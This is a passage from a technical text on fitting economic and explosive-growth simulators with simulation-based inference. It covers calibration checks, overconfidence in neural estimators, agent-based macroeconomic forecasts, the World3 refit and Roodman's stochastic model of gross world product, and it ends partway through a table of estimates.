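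Emulators can also supply training data for neural estimation. In *Simulation-Efficient Double-Flow Neural Posterior Estimation for Agent-Based Models*, Zhang, Li and Tang (2026) train one network to generate summary statistics for any θ, then train a posterior network on a mix of real simulations and these artificial pairs of θ and statistics. They tested this on the Brock–Hommes model, in which investors switch between rules for forecasting an asset's price. With 90% fewer simulator runs, the method could produce posteriors closer to the reference than standard neural estimation did, in less time. Results depended on the proportion of real to artificial pairs and the order of training. The artificial pairs add no information about the simulator beyond that in the real runs, so any error in the first network passes into the posterior. The evidence is limited to two settings of this model,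 which was chosen because its likelihood can be computed.

### Choosing between the four families

The time per run usually narrows the choice of method first. A hundred machines running for a week provide 16,800 machine-hours, enough for about 60 million runs at one second each, a million at one minute, 16,800 at one hour, or 840 at 20 hours.

| Family | Runs needed and suitable speed | Number of parameters | Fitting a new data set | What it returns |
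|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated moments and indirect inference | Thousands to hundreds of thousands; seconds or minutes per run | Dozens, if the search avoids local minima | A new search | One best value, with standard errors |
| Approximate Bayesian computation | Hundreds of thousands or more; about a second or less per run | Few, because each needs an informative statistic | Reuses stored runs with plain rejection; sequential versions start again | A sample from an approximate posterior |
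| Neural estimation | Thousands to 100,000; up to about an hour per run | Up to about ten in the standard benchmarks, with more in some applications | Almost no extra work if amortised; sequential versions start again | An approximate posterior, likelihood or ratio |
| Emulation | Hundreds to thousands; hours or days per run | About ten to twenty that strongly affect the output | Reuses the first wave; later waves cover only what the old data left | A set of values not ruled out, or a posterior for θ and the discrepancy |

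These limits are rough, and strong correlations between statistics or a very irregular simulator can change them a lot. The column on new data also shows how easily an analyst can test a fit by repeating it on artificial histories. With simulated moments at 2,000 runs per fit, 200 repetitions would take 400,000 runs.

The explicit discrepancy term comes from the emulation tradition, but the other families of methods can include one too. In approximate Bayesian computation, the analyst can choose the kernel to represent the discrepancy. In neural estimation, the analyst can add random discrepancies to the simulated histories before training. In both cases, the discrepancy is still confounded with θ.

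History matching also combines well with posterior networks. An analyst whose simulator takes an hour per run can use history matching to discard most of the parameter space, draw new values from the prior within the remaining region, and train a posterior network on simulations at those values. As with truncated sequential training, the ordinary loss stays correct if the discarded region had negligible posterior probability. This is likely because history matching uses cautious cutoffs, unless an emulator was badly wrong about a region where the simulator had never run.

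## Testing whether a fit can be trusted

Every method described so far returns an answer even when the computation has missed the simulator's correct posterior or the simulator describes the world badly. It is best to test the computation first, because a poor match with real data is hard to interpret when the fitting program might be faulty.

### Simulation-based calibration

Recovering the parameters of one artificial history is a weak test. Suppose that in the one-parameter test case θ is 0 and the noise is two standard deviations above zero, so x = 1. The exact posterior has a 90% interval from 0.06 to 1.54, which misses the true value. A faulty program that made the posterior standard deviation three times too large would give an interval containing the true value.

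Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, solve this by repeating the test at many parameter values:

1. Draw θ from the prior.
2. Simulate a history at that θ and fit it exactly as the real history will be fitted.
3. Draw, say, 99 values from the fitted posterior and count how many are below the true θ. This count is the rank, and it runs from 0 to 99.
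4. Repeat a few hundred times and plot a histogram of the ranks.

"Calibration" is used here in the statistical sense that stated probabilities match how often things happen. The procedure measures departures from calibration but does not correct them, so *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* (2022) adds "checking" to the procedure's name.

If the fit is exact, the true θ and the 99 draws come from the same distribution, the posterior given that history. The true value is then equally likely to take any of the 100 positions, so the histogram is flat apart from chance. With 200 repetitions sorted into ten bins, each bin should hold about 20, and 99% of the time a given bin will hold between about 10 and 32.

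The shape of the histogram indicates the type of error:

- **U-shaped:** the posteriors are too narrow. If their standard deviation is half what it should be, 26% of the ranks fall in the lowest tenth and another 26% in the highest.
- **Humped:** the posteriors are too wide. If their standard deviation is twice what it should be, the middle fifth holds 39% of the ranks and the end bins are almost empty.
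- **Sloping:** the posteriors are biased. If they are one standard deviation too high, 39% of the ranks fall in the lowest tenth and 1% in the highest.

Talts and colleagues used the check to show that a popular fast approximation, which fits a simple distribution to the posterior, gave a badly wrong posterior for the slope of an ordinary linear regression. They also tested a different approximation on a model of HIV prevalence in Kenya. The histogram of ranks looked flat, but a plot of their cumulative share showed slightly too many low ranks. They judged that approximation good enough for Kenya, where prevalence was about 5.4%, but not for a country where it was 0.1%.

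Consecutive draws from Markov chain Monte Carlo resemble one another, which produces spikes at both ends of the histogram even when the algorithm is correct. The analyst should therefore keep only widely spaced draws.

The check tests one number at a time, so it can miss errors in how parameters vary together. Suppose the posteriors for log λ and log β in the research law are equally wide and have a correlation of 0.95. A method that lost only the correlation would pass the check for λ and for β, but would overstate the uncertainty in log r by a factor of about 4.5. The analyst can catch this by also ranking r, because the check works for any single number computed from θ. For a forecaster, the most useful number to rank is often the forecast itself, such as the time to explosion.

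### Expected coverage

In the second check, the analyst fits many artificial histories, takes the 90% region of each posterior, and records the share of regions that contain the true θ. *A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?* (Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues, 2021) uses the smallest region that holds the stated probability. With several parameters, the check tests the whole joint posterior, including correlations, but a failure does not show which parameter caused it.

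If a posterior has the right mean but half the right standard deviation, its 90% interval extends only 0.82 correct standard deviations on either side of the mean instead of 1.645, so it contains the true value about 59% of the time. The table gives the results for several methods in the one-parameter test case.

| What the method returns | Posterior standard deviation | Coverage of 90% intervals | Ranks in the lowest tenth | Average log gain over the prior |
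|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 0.45 | 90% | 10% | 0.81 |
| Right mean, half the right standard deviation | 0.22 | 59% | 26% | 0.00 |
| Second round of sequential training, uncorrected | 0.33 | 77% | 18% | 0.65 |
| Rejection with a kernel of standard deviation 0.5 | 0.58 | 96% | 6% | 0.72 |
| The prior, whatever the data | 1.00 | 90% | 10% | 0.00 |

With 200 artificial histories, the measured coverage of a correct 90% interval has a standard error of about 2 points, so the check would probably detect the rejection method's 96% coverage. In the histogram, the method's 12 or so ranks in the lowest bin would look like chance.

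Both checks average over the prior. *Bayesian Workflow* (2020) notes that even exact Bayesian inference is not calibrated at each individual parameter value. In the test case, the exact 90% interval contains the truth 93% of the time when θ is 0 but only 80% of the time when θ is 2, because the prior pulls the estimate towards 0. If the forecast depends on an unusual parameter value, such as an r far above what the prior favours, coverage at that value may be lower than 90% even when the average is 90%.

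Local checks test accuracy for one data set. According to Deistler and colleagues, these checks typically need many more simulations, and some require training an additional network, which can also be wrong.

### When the posterior is just the prior

A method that ignores the data and returns the prior passes both checks, as the last row of the table shows. The true values come from the prior, so their ranks among other draws from it are uniform, and 90% of them lie in its 90% interval.

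The analyst should therefore also report how much each parameter's posterior has narrowed. A simple measure is one minus the ratio of posterior to prior variance, which is 0.8 for the exact posterior in the test case and 0 for a method that returns the prior. In the computer vision fit by Erdil and colleagues, the 90% interval for r shrank on a logarithmic scale to 15% of its prior width, while the interval for λ shrank only to 60%. Reporting both figures shows that the data were informative mainly about r.

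A parameter's distribution may barely narrow because the data contain no information about it or because the method failed to extract that information. The analyst can check by running the same method on artificial histories that should be informative, such as one with a sudden doubling of research input. If the distribution of λ still does not narrow, the method is probably at fault.

A posterior can also be too narrow, as in the second row of the table, so the last column combines accuracy and narrowness. It is the logarithm of the posterior density at the true θ minus the logarithm of the prior density there, averaged over artificial histories. A gain of 0.81 means that the posterior typically gives the true value about 2.2 times the density that the prior does. The posterior that is half as wide as it should be gains nothing, because its occasional large misses cancel the benefit of its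 narrowness.

*Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (Delaunoy, 2024) tests four neural methods on a simulated falling feather, and the results show why both calibration and informativeness need to be measured. A calibration test on 1,000 simulated falls rejected three of the methods but not the fourth, a ratio estimator. However, the ratio estimator was less informative than posterior estimation, one of the rejected methods, with an average log density at the true parameters of 0.90 against 1.55.

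### How often methods are overconfident

Hermans and colleagues measured expected coverage for the main methods in use in 2021: posterior and ratio estimation, the sequential versions of posterior, likelihood and ratio estimation, and plain and sequential approximate Bayesian computation. They used seven test problems, including a queue, an epidemic on a grid, predators and prey, and the gravitational waves from merging black holes. They inferred at most three parameters and used between 1,024 and 131,072 simulations.

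Every method was overconfident on at least one problem. Overconfidence was worse with few simulations, but running many did not guarantee good coverage. Overconfidence was worst for sequential methods and approximate Bayesian computation. Sequential methods may have failed because later rounds never returned to regions that a rough posterior had wrongly excluded. Approximate Bayesian computation sometimes failed even though it compared the full data. A loose tolerance makes the posterior too wide in the one-parameter test case, but in other problems it can shift the posterior to the wrong place.

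The study took months of computation, partly because a sequential method needs a new fit for every artificial history. Hermans and colleagues used 300 histories per setting for the sequential methods, which took an average of about 2,800 days of processor time per method, compared with 200 days for the reusable networks. They recommend reusable networks where the results need thorough checking.

The evidence predates diffusion networks and the truncated sequential methods. Delaunoy considers the truncated methods easier to check, because their networks remain valid in a region around the observed data. The standard coverage test does not work for networks that produce draws but no densities. Deistler and colleagues point to an alternative that needs only draws. It ranks the true θ among the posterior draws by distance from a random reference point.

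Hermans and colleagues argue that a posterior that is too wide does less harm than one that is too narrow, because failing to rule out a wrong value is better than ruling out the right one. This is reasonable for testing scientific hypotheses, but a forecaster needs accurate probabilities. If the correct posterior for r has mean 0.9 and standard deviation 0.1, the probability that r exceeds 1, which would mean a self-sustaining acceleration, is 16%. A posterior with twice the standard deviation would put it at 31%.

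### Remedies for overconfidence

The easiest remedy is to train an ensemble of networks on the same simulations, each from a different random starting point, and average their posteriors. The average is wider where the networks disagree. In the study by Hermans and colleagues, ensembles of five always had higher coverage than the average single network, but some were still overconfident. Training each network on a different random resample of the simulations did not always help, perhaps because each resample contained fewer distinct runs.

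Another remedy is to relabel the intervals. If the coverage test shows that a network's nominal 99.9% intervals contain the truth 90% of the time, as they would if its standard deviations were half the correct size, the analyst can report them as 90% intervals. This requires no new training, but it corrects coverage only on average.

Balanced training, which Delaunoy and colleagues developed first for ratio estimation, changes the loss. The classifier in that method gives each pair of θ and x a probability d of being a true match. A balanced classifier satisfies

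(average d over true pairs) + (average d over shuffled pairs) = 1

The analyst adds a penalty to the loss, equal to 100 times the squared departure from this condition. The best possible classifier satisfies the condition, so with unlimited simulations the penalty does not change the answer. A classifier that always outputs 0.5 also satisfies it, and its posterior is the prior. One that averages 0.9 on true pairs and 0.2 on shuffled ones does not, because it predicts a match too readily. Delaunoy proves that a balanced classifier is no more confident than the best one on average, though not necessarily for each history. This tends to leave the posterior somewhere between the prior and the exact answer. In experiments, balanced methods were often either close to calibrated or underconfident, so balancing usually makes the posterior less informative.

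Delaunoy proposes using Bayesian neural networks when the simulator is slow and few runs are available. These use a probability distribution over the network's weights, so the final posterior averages over many networks that are consistent with the training runs. This reduced overconfidence compared with similar methods that lack such a distribution.

### When the simulator is wrong

All the checks so far use histories from the analyst's own simulator, so they can't show whether the simulator resembles the world. Suppose expected annual growth rose steadily from 1% to 3% over the past 50 years and keeps rising at the same pace, with annual shocks that have a standard deviation of 3 points. An analyst who fits a random walk with constant drift will pass every calibration check. But the 90% interval for average growth over the next 25 years would contain the actual average only about 35% of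 the time.

More data do not solve this. Sun and colleagues note that when the simulator is wrong, the posterior can concentrate on "pseudo-true" parameter values, which give the best fit but may have no real meaning. O'Hagan's frictionless machine was an example.

With approximate Bayesian computation, the best-fitting parameter values also depend on the distance function. As the record lengthens and the tolerance shrinks, the kept values converge on those whose simulated statistics can come closest to the observed ones. If growth averaged 1% in one half of a long record and 3% in the other, a constant-drift simulator can converge on any rate in between, depending on the weights, just as with simulated moments. The usual rule of keeping the closest 0.1% of runs always returns a sample, even when no run fits well, so the analyst should also report how close the kept runs came. If their distance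 levels off well above zero as the number of runs grows, the simulator probably cannot reproduce the statistics.

Neural estimators can also return meaningless answers for histories unlike their training data. Khoo and colleagues call the difference between the real process and the training distribution the "simulation gap".

Changing the simulator after a failed check creates the same gap between the new simulator and the network trained on the old one. *Adapting Neural Posterior Estimators for Simulation-Based Inference in Agent-Based Models* (Zhang, Li and Tang, 2026) updates the old network with a limited number of runs from the new simulator instead of starting again. Across several economic models, updating recovered the main features of the new posteriors and in some cases took less computation, but none of the four ways of updating was consistently the most accurate. An analyst who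 revises the simulator should therefore run the calibration checks again.

### Detecting a wrong simulator

The first test, done before any fitting, is to check whether the observed statistics lie among the simulated ones. The analyst computes a single distance between the observed statistics and the simulated average, measured in standard deviations and allowing for correlations, then reports the share of simulated histories that lie at least as far from that average. In the one-parameter test case, that share is 37% for x = 1 and practically zero for x = 10. Passing this test means little if the prior is so broad that the simulator can produce almost anything.

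After the fit, the analyst runs a posterior predictive check by drawing parameter values from the fitted posterior, running the simulator at each, and comparing the new histories with the real one. For x = 10, the posterior has mean 8, and new observations simulated from it have a standard deviation of 0.67, so the real observation is three standard deviations away. This is a milder warning than the nine standard deviations of the first test, because the fit has already moved towards the data.

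A failed posterior predictive check can also mean that the training set was too small. Deistler and colleagues point out that an overconfident posterior can pass the check perfectly if it has collapsed onto the best-fitting value, so the check cannot replace the coverage test.

The check is most useful on features the fit did not use. If the analyst fits constant drift to total growth alone, the simulated histories will match total growth almost by construction. But if growth in the 50-year record averaged 1% in the first half and 3% in the second, only about 2% of simulated histories would have as large a difference between the halves. Goodness-of-fit tests on gross world product work the same way.

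A simulator can pass these tests and still forecast badly, because the part that is wrong may matter only in the future. One can explore this by generating artificial histories from a rival simulator, fitting the original one to them, and measuring the coverage of its forecasts. The 35% figure above comes from such a test. The test shows how much the forecast depends on an assumption that the data may be too weak to check, but not how likely the rival is to be right.

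### What robust methods gain and cost

Tempering, or raising the likelihood to a power β below 1, widens the posterior. Sun and colleagues can train one network for many values of β by reweighting a single stored set of simulations. On four benchmark problems, it was competitive with slower samplers that must be rerun for every data set and β. But tempering makes the posterior converge more slowly without changing the value it converges to. In O'Hagan's example, the true value was more than six standard deviations from the estimate after 91 observations, and with β = 0.5 it would still be more than four away. Bringing it within two would take a β of about 0.09, and an analyst who didn't know the true value would have little reason to choose that.

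Other methods alter the summary statistics so that they leave out whatever the simulator gets wrong. Some use the real data during training, which, as Khoo and colleagues note, means that the network can't be reused for other data sets. Their own method for handling outliers keeps the network reusable because it doesn't change the network after training. It adjusts the observed statistic only when a distance test detects a mismatch. But it can't correct a growth simulator that lacks an important mechanism.

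A third approach adds an explicit error term, like the discrepancy term used with emulators. This term is again confounded with θ, and the network often has to be trained with it.

### What to ask for

Before believing a calibrated forecast, a reader should ask to see:

- rank histograms and coverage for the parameters and for the forecast itself, from at least 200 artificial histories as short and noisy as the real one;
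- the prior and posterior for every parameter side by side, and the forecast under a second defensible prior;
- the position of the observed statistics among the simulated ones;
- simulated histories from the fitted posterior, compared with the real one on features that the fit did not use;
- forecasts of held-back data, scored against a simple rival such as constant growth;
- the assumed size of the simulator's error, and the forecast if that error were twice as large;
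- the forecast from at least one simulator with a different structure that fits the past about as well.

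## Calibrated economic simulators and their forecasts

Agent-based models of an economy add up the decisions of individual firms, households and banks to get output, prices and employment. In Sebastian Poledna and colleagues' 2023 model of Austria, for example, each simulated firm sets a production target every quarter, then hires workers, buys materials and borrows from a bank to meet it.

Economists have rarely fitted such models formally. Wiese, Kaszowska-Mojsa and colleagues (2024), in *Forecasting Macroeconomic Dynamics using a Calibrated Data-Driven Agent-based Model*, reviewed ten models or families of models and found a formal calibration procedure for only three. Most modellers chose plausible parameter values or copied them from other studies, then checked that the simulator reproduced stylised facts.

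### Method comparisons on small models

Comparisons of fitting methods mostly use small models with known parameters. The usual test cases are two models of financial markets, the Brock–Hommes model and one by Reiner Franke and Frank Westerhoff. In the Franke–Westerhoff model, some traders follow price trends and others expect prices to return to a fundamental value.

In a comparison circulated in 2019 and published in a journal in 2020, Platt found that a simple Bayesian method by Jakob Grazzini and colleagues beat several more sophisticated methods that return a single best value of θ. For each θ, the Grazzini method simulates many series, smooths the simulated values into one probability distribution, and multiplies the probabilities of the observed values. This treats the observations as independent draws and ignores their order.

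Platt then replaced the smoothing step with a small neural network, trained from scratch at each θ, that predicts the distribution of each value from the three before it. Platt compared the two versions on ten artificial data sets of 1,000 observations each, generated from the two market models and a random walk whose drift or volatility changes partway through. The neural version's estimates were closer to the true parameters overall on all ten data sets, and closer for 22 of the 27 parameters. Its posteriors were also usually narrower, but Platt had no reference posterior to check whether they were the right width.

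The random walk is the most instructive case for a growth forecaster. In one version, the drift rose from 0.4 to 0.7 after observation 700, while the standard deviation of the shocks rose from 1 to 2. The neural method estimated a rise from 0.51 to 0.69, but the Grazzini method estimated a slight fall, from 0.53 to 0.50. Even an ideal method would have found the rise to be only about 2.5 standard errors from zero, and the 1,000 observations would cover 250 years if they were quarterly.

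Both methods need new simulations at every step of the Markov chain. With Platt's 100 series at each θ, a chain of 100,000 steps requires ten million simulated histories. Dyer and colleagues therefore tested neural posterior and ratio estimation, which separate the simulations from the sampling, and found that they typically gave more accurate posteriors with far fewer simulations. They also objected that earlier comparisons had mostly scored the distance between the estimate and the true value, although a Bayesian method is meant to get the whole distribution right. Their other objection, which matters even more for growth models, concerned the assumptions of the earlier methods. The Grazzini method assumes that the economy fluctuates around a stable level, and Platt's network assumes that the same rule links each period to the next, but economists often build agent-based models to study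 economies where neither assumption holds.

Two papers from 2026 try to reduce the number of simulations further. In one, Zhang and colleagues trained a posterior network on 10,000 runs of the Brock–Hommes model, changed how readily traders switch strategies, and updated the network with 2,500 runs of the new version. They measured error as the average distance that draws from the estimated posterior would have to move to match the reference posterior. Over 20 repeated fits, the median error was 0.14 for the best updating method and 0.29 for the worst, compared with 0.71 for a single network trained from scratch on 2,500 runs. In a second test, they kept the simulator the same and changed only the observed data. Updating gave errors of 0.21 to 0.28 and training from scratch gave 0.23, so reusing the old network made little difference.

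In the same paper's Franke–Westerhoff results, better training could not produce a precise estimate of the parameter that governs how strongly past profits affect traders' choice of strategy. Whichever way the researchers trained the network, its 90% interval covered about 87% of the prior's range on average. The uniform prior's own 90% interval covers 90%, so series of 98 observations contained almost no information about this parameter. Platt estimated it from 1,000 observations, and the posterior standard deviation was still about half the prior's.

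The other paper, on artificial training pairs, reports the larger saving. Zhang and colleagues used 1,000 runs of the Brock–Hommes model plus 9,000 artificial pairs, where the standard method used 10,000 runs. The average error fell from 0.40 to 0.31 in one setting and from 0.18 to 0.15 in the other, although the median error did not improve in the second setting. Average computing time fell from more than an hour to between 10 and 16 minutes. For a simulator that takes an hour per run, avoiding 9,000 runs would save more than a year on one machine. But the test used one simulated observation per setting, so it does not show whether the intervals would have the right coverage across many histories.

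Zhang and colleagues also simulated new price paths from each fitted posterior in the first setting and compared the median path with the observed one. The standard method had the lowest error, 0.37, although its posterior was further from the reference than that of the method with artificial pairs. The method with artificial pairs had an error of 0.58, and draws from the reference posterior had 0.66. They do not explain this discrepancy. The result is a reason not to choose between fits by how closely their median path follows the past.

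### Reading an economy from its accounts

Older agent-based models start their agents in random states and are meant to resemble a generic economy. These models cannot forecast a particular country's growth next year because they do not start from that country's current state. Poledna and colleagues instead set the starting state of Austria's firms and households to match the national accounts and other official statistics. They took every parameter directly from data or estimated it separately from time series, so they did not have to fit any parameters by running the simulator.

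According to Wiese and colleagues, this was the first attempt to compare an agent-based model's forecasts of the whole economy with those of statistical and dynamic stochastic general equilibrium models on data that none of the models had used. They credit it with showing that agent-based models could match the other models and might outperform them.

Wiese and colleagues extended the approach to all 38 member countries of the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies. Their simulator runs one country at a time, with 18 industries, and trades with a single agent that represents the rest of the world. Each simulated household or firm stands for 1,000 real ones. Most of the numbers come from records:

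- The OECD's input-output tables show which industries buy from which.
- World Bank data give tax rates and government spending.
- A European Central Bank survey supplies household income, wealth and debt.
- Company accounts supply the balance sheets of firms and banks.

The researchers estimated only seven parameters by comparing simulations with data, five for firms' production targets and two for their prices. Three of the seven are on-off switches, one of which controls whether a firm's price responds to demand for its own products. They tried all eight combinations of these switches and kept the one with the smallest error in GDP growth from 1990 to early 2013. In every country, the best combination had all three switches off, which removed the firm-specific influences on expected growth and prices.

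The other four are fractions between 0 and 1, each with a uniform prior. Three of them say how far firms take shortages into account when they plan. If a firm expects demand Q and its workforce can produce H, its planned output cannot exceed

Q + χ(H − Q)

If Q = 100 and H = 90, a firm plans for at most 90 when χ = 1, and for up to 100 when χ = 0, in which case it tries to hire. The Austrian estimate of χ for labour was 0.53, which puts the limit at 94.7. Its posterior standard deviation was about 0.14, roughly half the prior's. The estimate for materials was 0.03, so Austrian firms in the fitted simulator almost ignore shortages of materials when they plan. In Poledna's model, firms limit their plans to what past resources allowed, which Wiese and colleagues consider an unrealistic limit on growth.

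This fit used five mean growth rates from 1990 to early 2013: those of real GDP, prices, household consumption, government consumption and investment. Like total growth, these averages don't show whether growth was speeding up or slowing down.

### The three-year forecast record

Wiese and colleagues forecast up to three years ahead for every country, starting in each of the 20 quarters from the beginning of 2013 to the end of 2017. They compared the results with forecasts from an AR(1) model, a simple formula that predicts next quarter's growth from this quarter's, and from Poledna's model, which they ran for all 38 countries. The table shows the AR(1) model's median error and how much lower each simulator's error was, so a negative figure means the simulator did worse. The last column in each half is for the version fitted by neural posterior estimation.

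| Variable | AR(1) error, 1 year | Poledna's model | Wiese and colleagues | AR(1) error, 3 years | Poledna's model | Wiese and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real GDP | 0.010 | −9% | 43% | 0.011 | −10% | 62% |
| Inflation | 0.012 | 2% | 50% | 0.012 | 2% | 63% |
| Household consumption | 0.011 | −19% | 38% | 0.012 | −22% | 44% |
| Government consumption | 0.012 | −1% | 59% | 0.013 | 0% | 45% |
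| Investment | 0.043 | 28% | 57% | 0.049 | 31% | 58% |

The fitted simulator beat the AR(1) model on every variable. It also beat Poledna's model overall in 33 of the 38 countries. Ratio estimation gave similar results. Except on investment, Poledna's model never beat the AR(1) model by more than 4%, and on household consumption it was clearly worse. This was a harder test than the one Poledna's model was built for, since Poledna's team designed it around Austrian data and rival researchers ran it elsewhere.

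Several features of the test make the gains look larger or more certain than they are. The AR(1) model is a weak benchmark, and the comparison includes no equilibrium model or professional forecast. The researchers also scored individual runs rather than the average of many, which favours simulators whose runs vary little. A run from a simulator with the right mean and the right amount of randomness would typically have about 1.4 times the error of a noise-free forecast with the same mean. The researchers chose the seven parameters that seemed to improve forecasts most. If that judgement drew on forecasts from the test period, the reported errors are too low.

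Their second comparison gives a more modest result. For each country and starting date, they estimated a Bayes factor, the ratio of the probabilities that two models assign to the observed data after averaging over their priors. About 65% of the 760 factors favoured their simulator over Poledna's. Wiese and colleagues say their uniform prior probably disadvantages their model here. The 760 cases are far from independent, since the forecast periods overlap and the economies share many shocks.

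### What three years say about fifty

The record is good evidence that starting from detailed accounts and fitting a few behavioural parameters can improve forecasts up to three years ahead. It is much weaker evidence about growth over decades, partly because the simulator forecasts growth from past data. Each firm expects its demand to be last quarter's demand multiplied by one plus a forecast growth rate for its industry. This works well over three years, when growth rates seldom change much. Over 50 years, even a detailed simulator would largely be extrapolating the old trend.

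A small, persistent mistake would also barely affect the error measure. The AR(1) errors in the table hardly increase between one year and three, which suggests they describe growth rates rather than levels. A simulator that overstated GDP growth by 0.1 percentage points every quarter would raise an error of 1.1 points to only 1.105, but after 50 years its level of GDP would be 22% too high.

The test period was also unusually uniform, since most of the forecasts cover the steady expansion between the financial crisis and the pandemic. Only the last few starting dates reach into 2020, and they have little effect on the median over all 20. A simulator could forecast the expansion years well even if its parameters for how an economy responds to a large change were badly wrong, because the data from those years would not show the error.

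### The World3 refit

World3 is one of the few economic simulators old enough to test against half a century of data. A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that included Donella and Dennis Meadows built it for *The Limits to Growth* (1972). It tracks world totals for population, industrial capital, food, pollution and non-renewable resources, each of which can affect the others, and does not simulate individual agents. In its standard run, output grows into the twenty-first century and then falls steeply as resources become harder to extract.

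Gaya Herrington (2021), in *Update to Limits to Growth*, compared data with four scenarios from a later version of the model. All four fitted fairly well, partly because several of their curves barely separate before 2020. Of the two that fitted best, one assumes larger resources and ends in collapse from pollution, while the other assumes rapid technological progress and ends in a milder decline. Decades of agreement with data therefore could not settle which ending to expect.

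Arjuna Nebel and colleagues (2023), in *Recalibration of Limits to Growth*, went further and changed the parameters of the 2005 version step by step to fit world data better. The largest relative changes were to the lifetime of industrial capital, the delay before pollution takes effect, and the time needed to develop land for cities and industry. Most variables peak higher and a few years later than in the 2005 version, but the refitted run still shows overshoot and collapse, with the turning point in the coming decade.

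World3 still predicts a collapse after refitting, but this only weakly supports the prediction. The refit changed the numbers in the equations and kept the feedbacks that produce the collapse, so it could not test them. In 1992 the economist William Nordhaus objected that the decline in an earlier version depended on pessimistic assumptions about technology and resources, and a closer fit to data from a period of growth does not address this objection. A stronger test would fit World3 and a rival with different feedbacks to the same data up to, say, 1990, and score both on the decades since. Even then, the data would cover only the rise, and the two simulators could still disagree about whether a fall follows.

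## Fitting an explosive-growth model to gross world product

Half a century of data was not enough to determine how World3 ends. Estimates of gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world produces in a year, go back more than 10,000 years and include large accelerations that recent decades lack. In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), David Roodman, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, fitted a random model of accelerating growth to this record. He chose the model so that its likelihood would have a known formula, which let him use ordinary maximum likelihood instead of methods for intractable likelihoods.

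### Growth that rises with size

The model starts from an equation in which a larger economy grows faster:

dy/dt = s·y^(1+B)

The growth rate is s·y^B, where y is GWP and s is a constant. If B is 0, growth is exponential. If B is above 0, the growth rate rises with y, which economists call hyperbolic or superexponential growth.

Define x = y^(−B). By the chain rule,

dx/dt = −B·y^(−B−1) · s·y^(1+B) = −B·s

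So x falls in a straight line and reaches zero on a definite date, when y = x^(−1/B) becomes infinite. The time left is x₀/(B·s), which equals 1/(B·g₀), where g₀ is the current growth rate. With B = 0.55 and growth of 3% a year, it is about 61 years. Each doubling of y takes 68% as long as the one before (2^(−0.55) ≈ 0.68), so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time.

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted this curve to 2,000 years of world population data and found that it reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. The population growth rate instead peaked at 2.1% in 1968 and had halved by 2020.

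### Noise that keeps the likelihood

A smooth curve has no room for plagues, wars or lucky inventions, so Roodman adds random shocks:

dY = (s·Y^(1+B) + δ·Y)dt + σ·√(Y · Y^(1+B)) dW

The term δ·Y allows for growth or decay at a constant rate, whatever the size of the economy. The last term adds noise, where dW is a normal draw with mean zero and variance dt, and σ sets the size of the shocks. A shock changes the level of GWP and therefore all later growth, so an early positive shock can bring the takeoff forward by thousands of years.

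Roodman chose the odd-looking noise term because the same change of variable, X = Y^(−B), then simplifies the whole equation:

dX = (bX + c)dt + √(2aX) dW

with a = σ²B²/2, b = −Bδ and c = −Bs + σ²B(B+1)/2. The mathematician William Feller studied this process in 1951, and finance uses a version of it to model interest rates. Its transition density, the probability of each value of X at a later date given its value now, has a known formula. The formula works for any gap between readings, whether one year or 5,000. Multiplying the densities for successive readings gives the likelihood, as with the research law when technology and research input are both on record.

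The formula also gives the distribution of the explosion date. If δ is negligible, as it is in Roodman's preferred fit for the modern economy, the time left before the explosion is X₀/a divided by a gamma-distributed random number with shape 1 − c/a. In that fit, X₀/a is about 648 for 2019 and the shape is 23.8. Half of the simulated histories then explode by 2047, and 90% explode between about 2039 and 2059. This range reflects only the randomness of history, because the parameters are held at their best estimates.

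This is convenient, but B now controls the size of the shocks as well as the acceleration. Roodman warns that this may lead the fit to misjudge how random economic history has been.

### The data

GWP is population times income per head. For population, Roodman uses Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's atlas for 10,000 BCE to 1400 CE, Angus Maddison's estimates for 1500 to 2010, and United Nations figures after that. Some fits add rough figures for 1 million, 300,000 and 25,000 BCE that Edward Deevey published in 1960.

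There is much less data on income. For 10,000 BCE and earlier, Roodman sets income per head at $400 a year (in 1990 dollars), which is Maddison's figure for bare subsistence. This gives a GWP of $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE, when the population was 4 million. Maddison supplies incomes for the years 1, 1000 and 1500 and for later dates. For the 18 other dates before 1500, Roodman interpolates by assuming that the logarithm of income rose in proportion to the logarithm of population. As a result, average income in the series falls from $551 to $541 between 1300 and 1400, although historians think the Black Death raised incomes in Europe.

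To allow for errors in the GWP figures, Roodman takes uncertainty ranges from HYDE, a database of past population and land use. The ranges narrow from ±100% in 10,000 BCE to ±75% in 1 CE, ±25% in 1700 and ±1% from 2000 onwards. An observation with uncertainty h gets the weight 1/(1 + 2h²), so the oldest figures count a third as much as modern ones. This reduces the influence of uncertain figures but does not treat true GWP as a hidden state, in which case the likelihood formula would no longer apply.

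### Testing the estimator on artificial histories

Before Roodman, Michael Kremer (1993) fitted a similar equation to population by nonlinear least squares. That method predicts the growth rate between two readings from the level at the first, and treats the difference between predicted and actual growth as an independent error. It leaves out the effect of a shock early in an interval on growth later in that interval, so its assumptions for ten-year intervals contradict those for five-year intervals.

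Roodman compared the two estimators on 10,000 artificial histories from the fitted model, each starting at $1.6 billion and sampled at 36 dates with the same relative spacing as the real ones. The true B was 0.552. Maximum likelihood estimated it with a standard deviation of 0.05 and almost no bias. Least squares had a standard deviation of 0.136 and a bias of 0.019, so it would need roughly seven times as much data to match the precision of maximum likelihood. This parameter-recovery test is good evidence that the fitting program works, though it covers only one parameter setting.

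### Estimates from four samples

Roodman fitted the model with and without Deevey's three early figures, and with either annual data or one reading per decade after 1950. The decade version also keeps 2019. The median explosion year is the year by which gross world product has reached infinity in half of the histories simulated from 2019 onwards. Standard errors are in brackets. The last column is derived from the fitted parameters, with an adjustment for the noise, and is not in Roodman's paper.

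| Sample | Observations | B | Median explosion year | Implied growth in 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 1 million BCE, annual after 1950 | 100 | 0.518 (0.028) | 2060 (9) | 4.7% |
| From 1 million BCE, by decade after 1950 | 38 | 0.629 (0.041) | 2041 (7) | 6.9% |
| From 10,000 BCE, annual after 1950 | 97 | 0.429 (0.042) | 2073 (14) | 4.2% |
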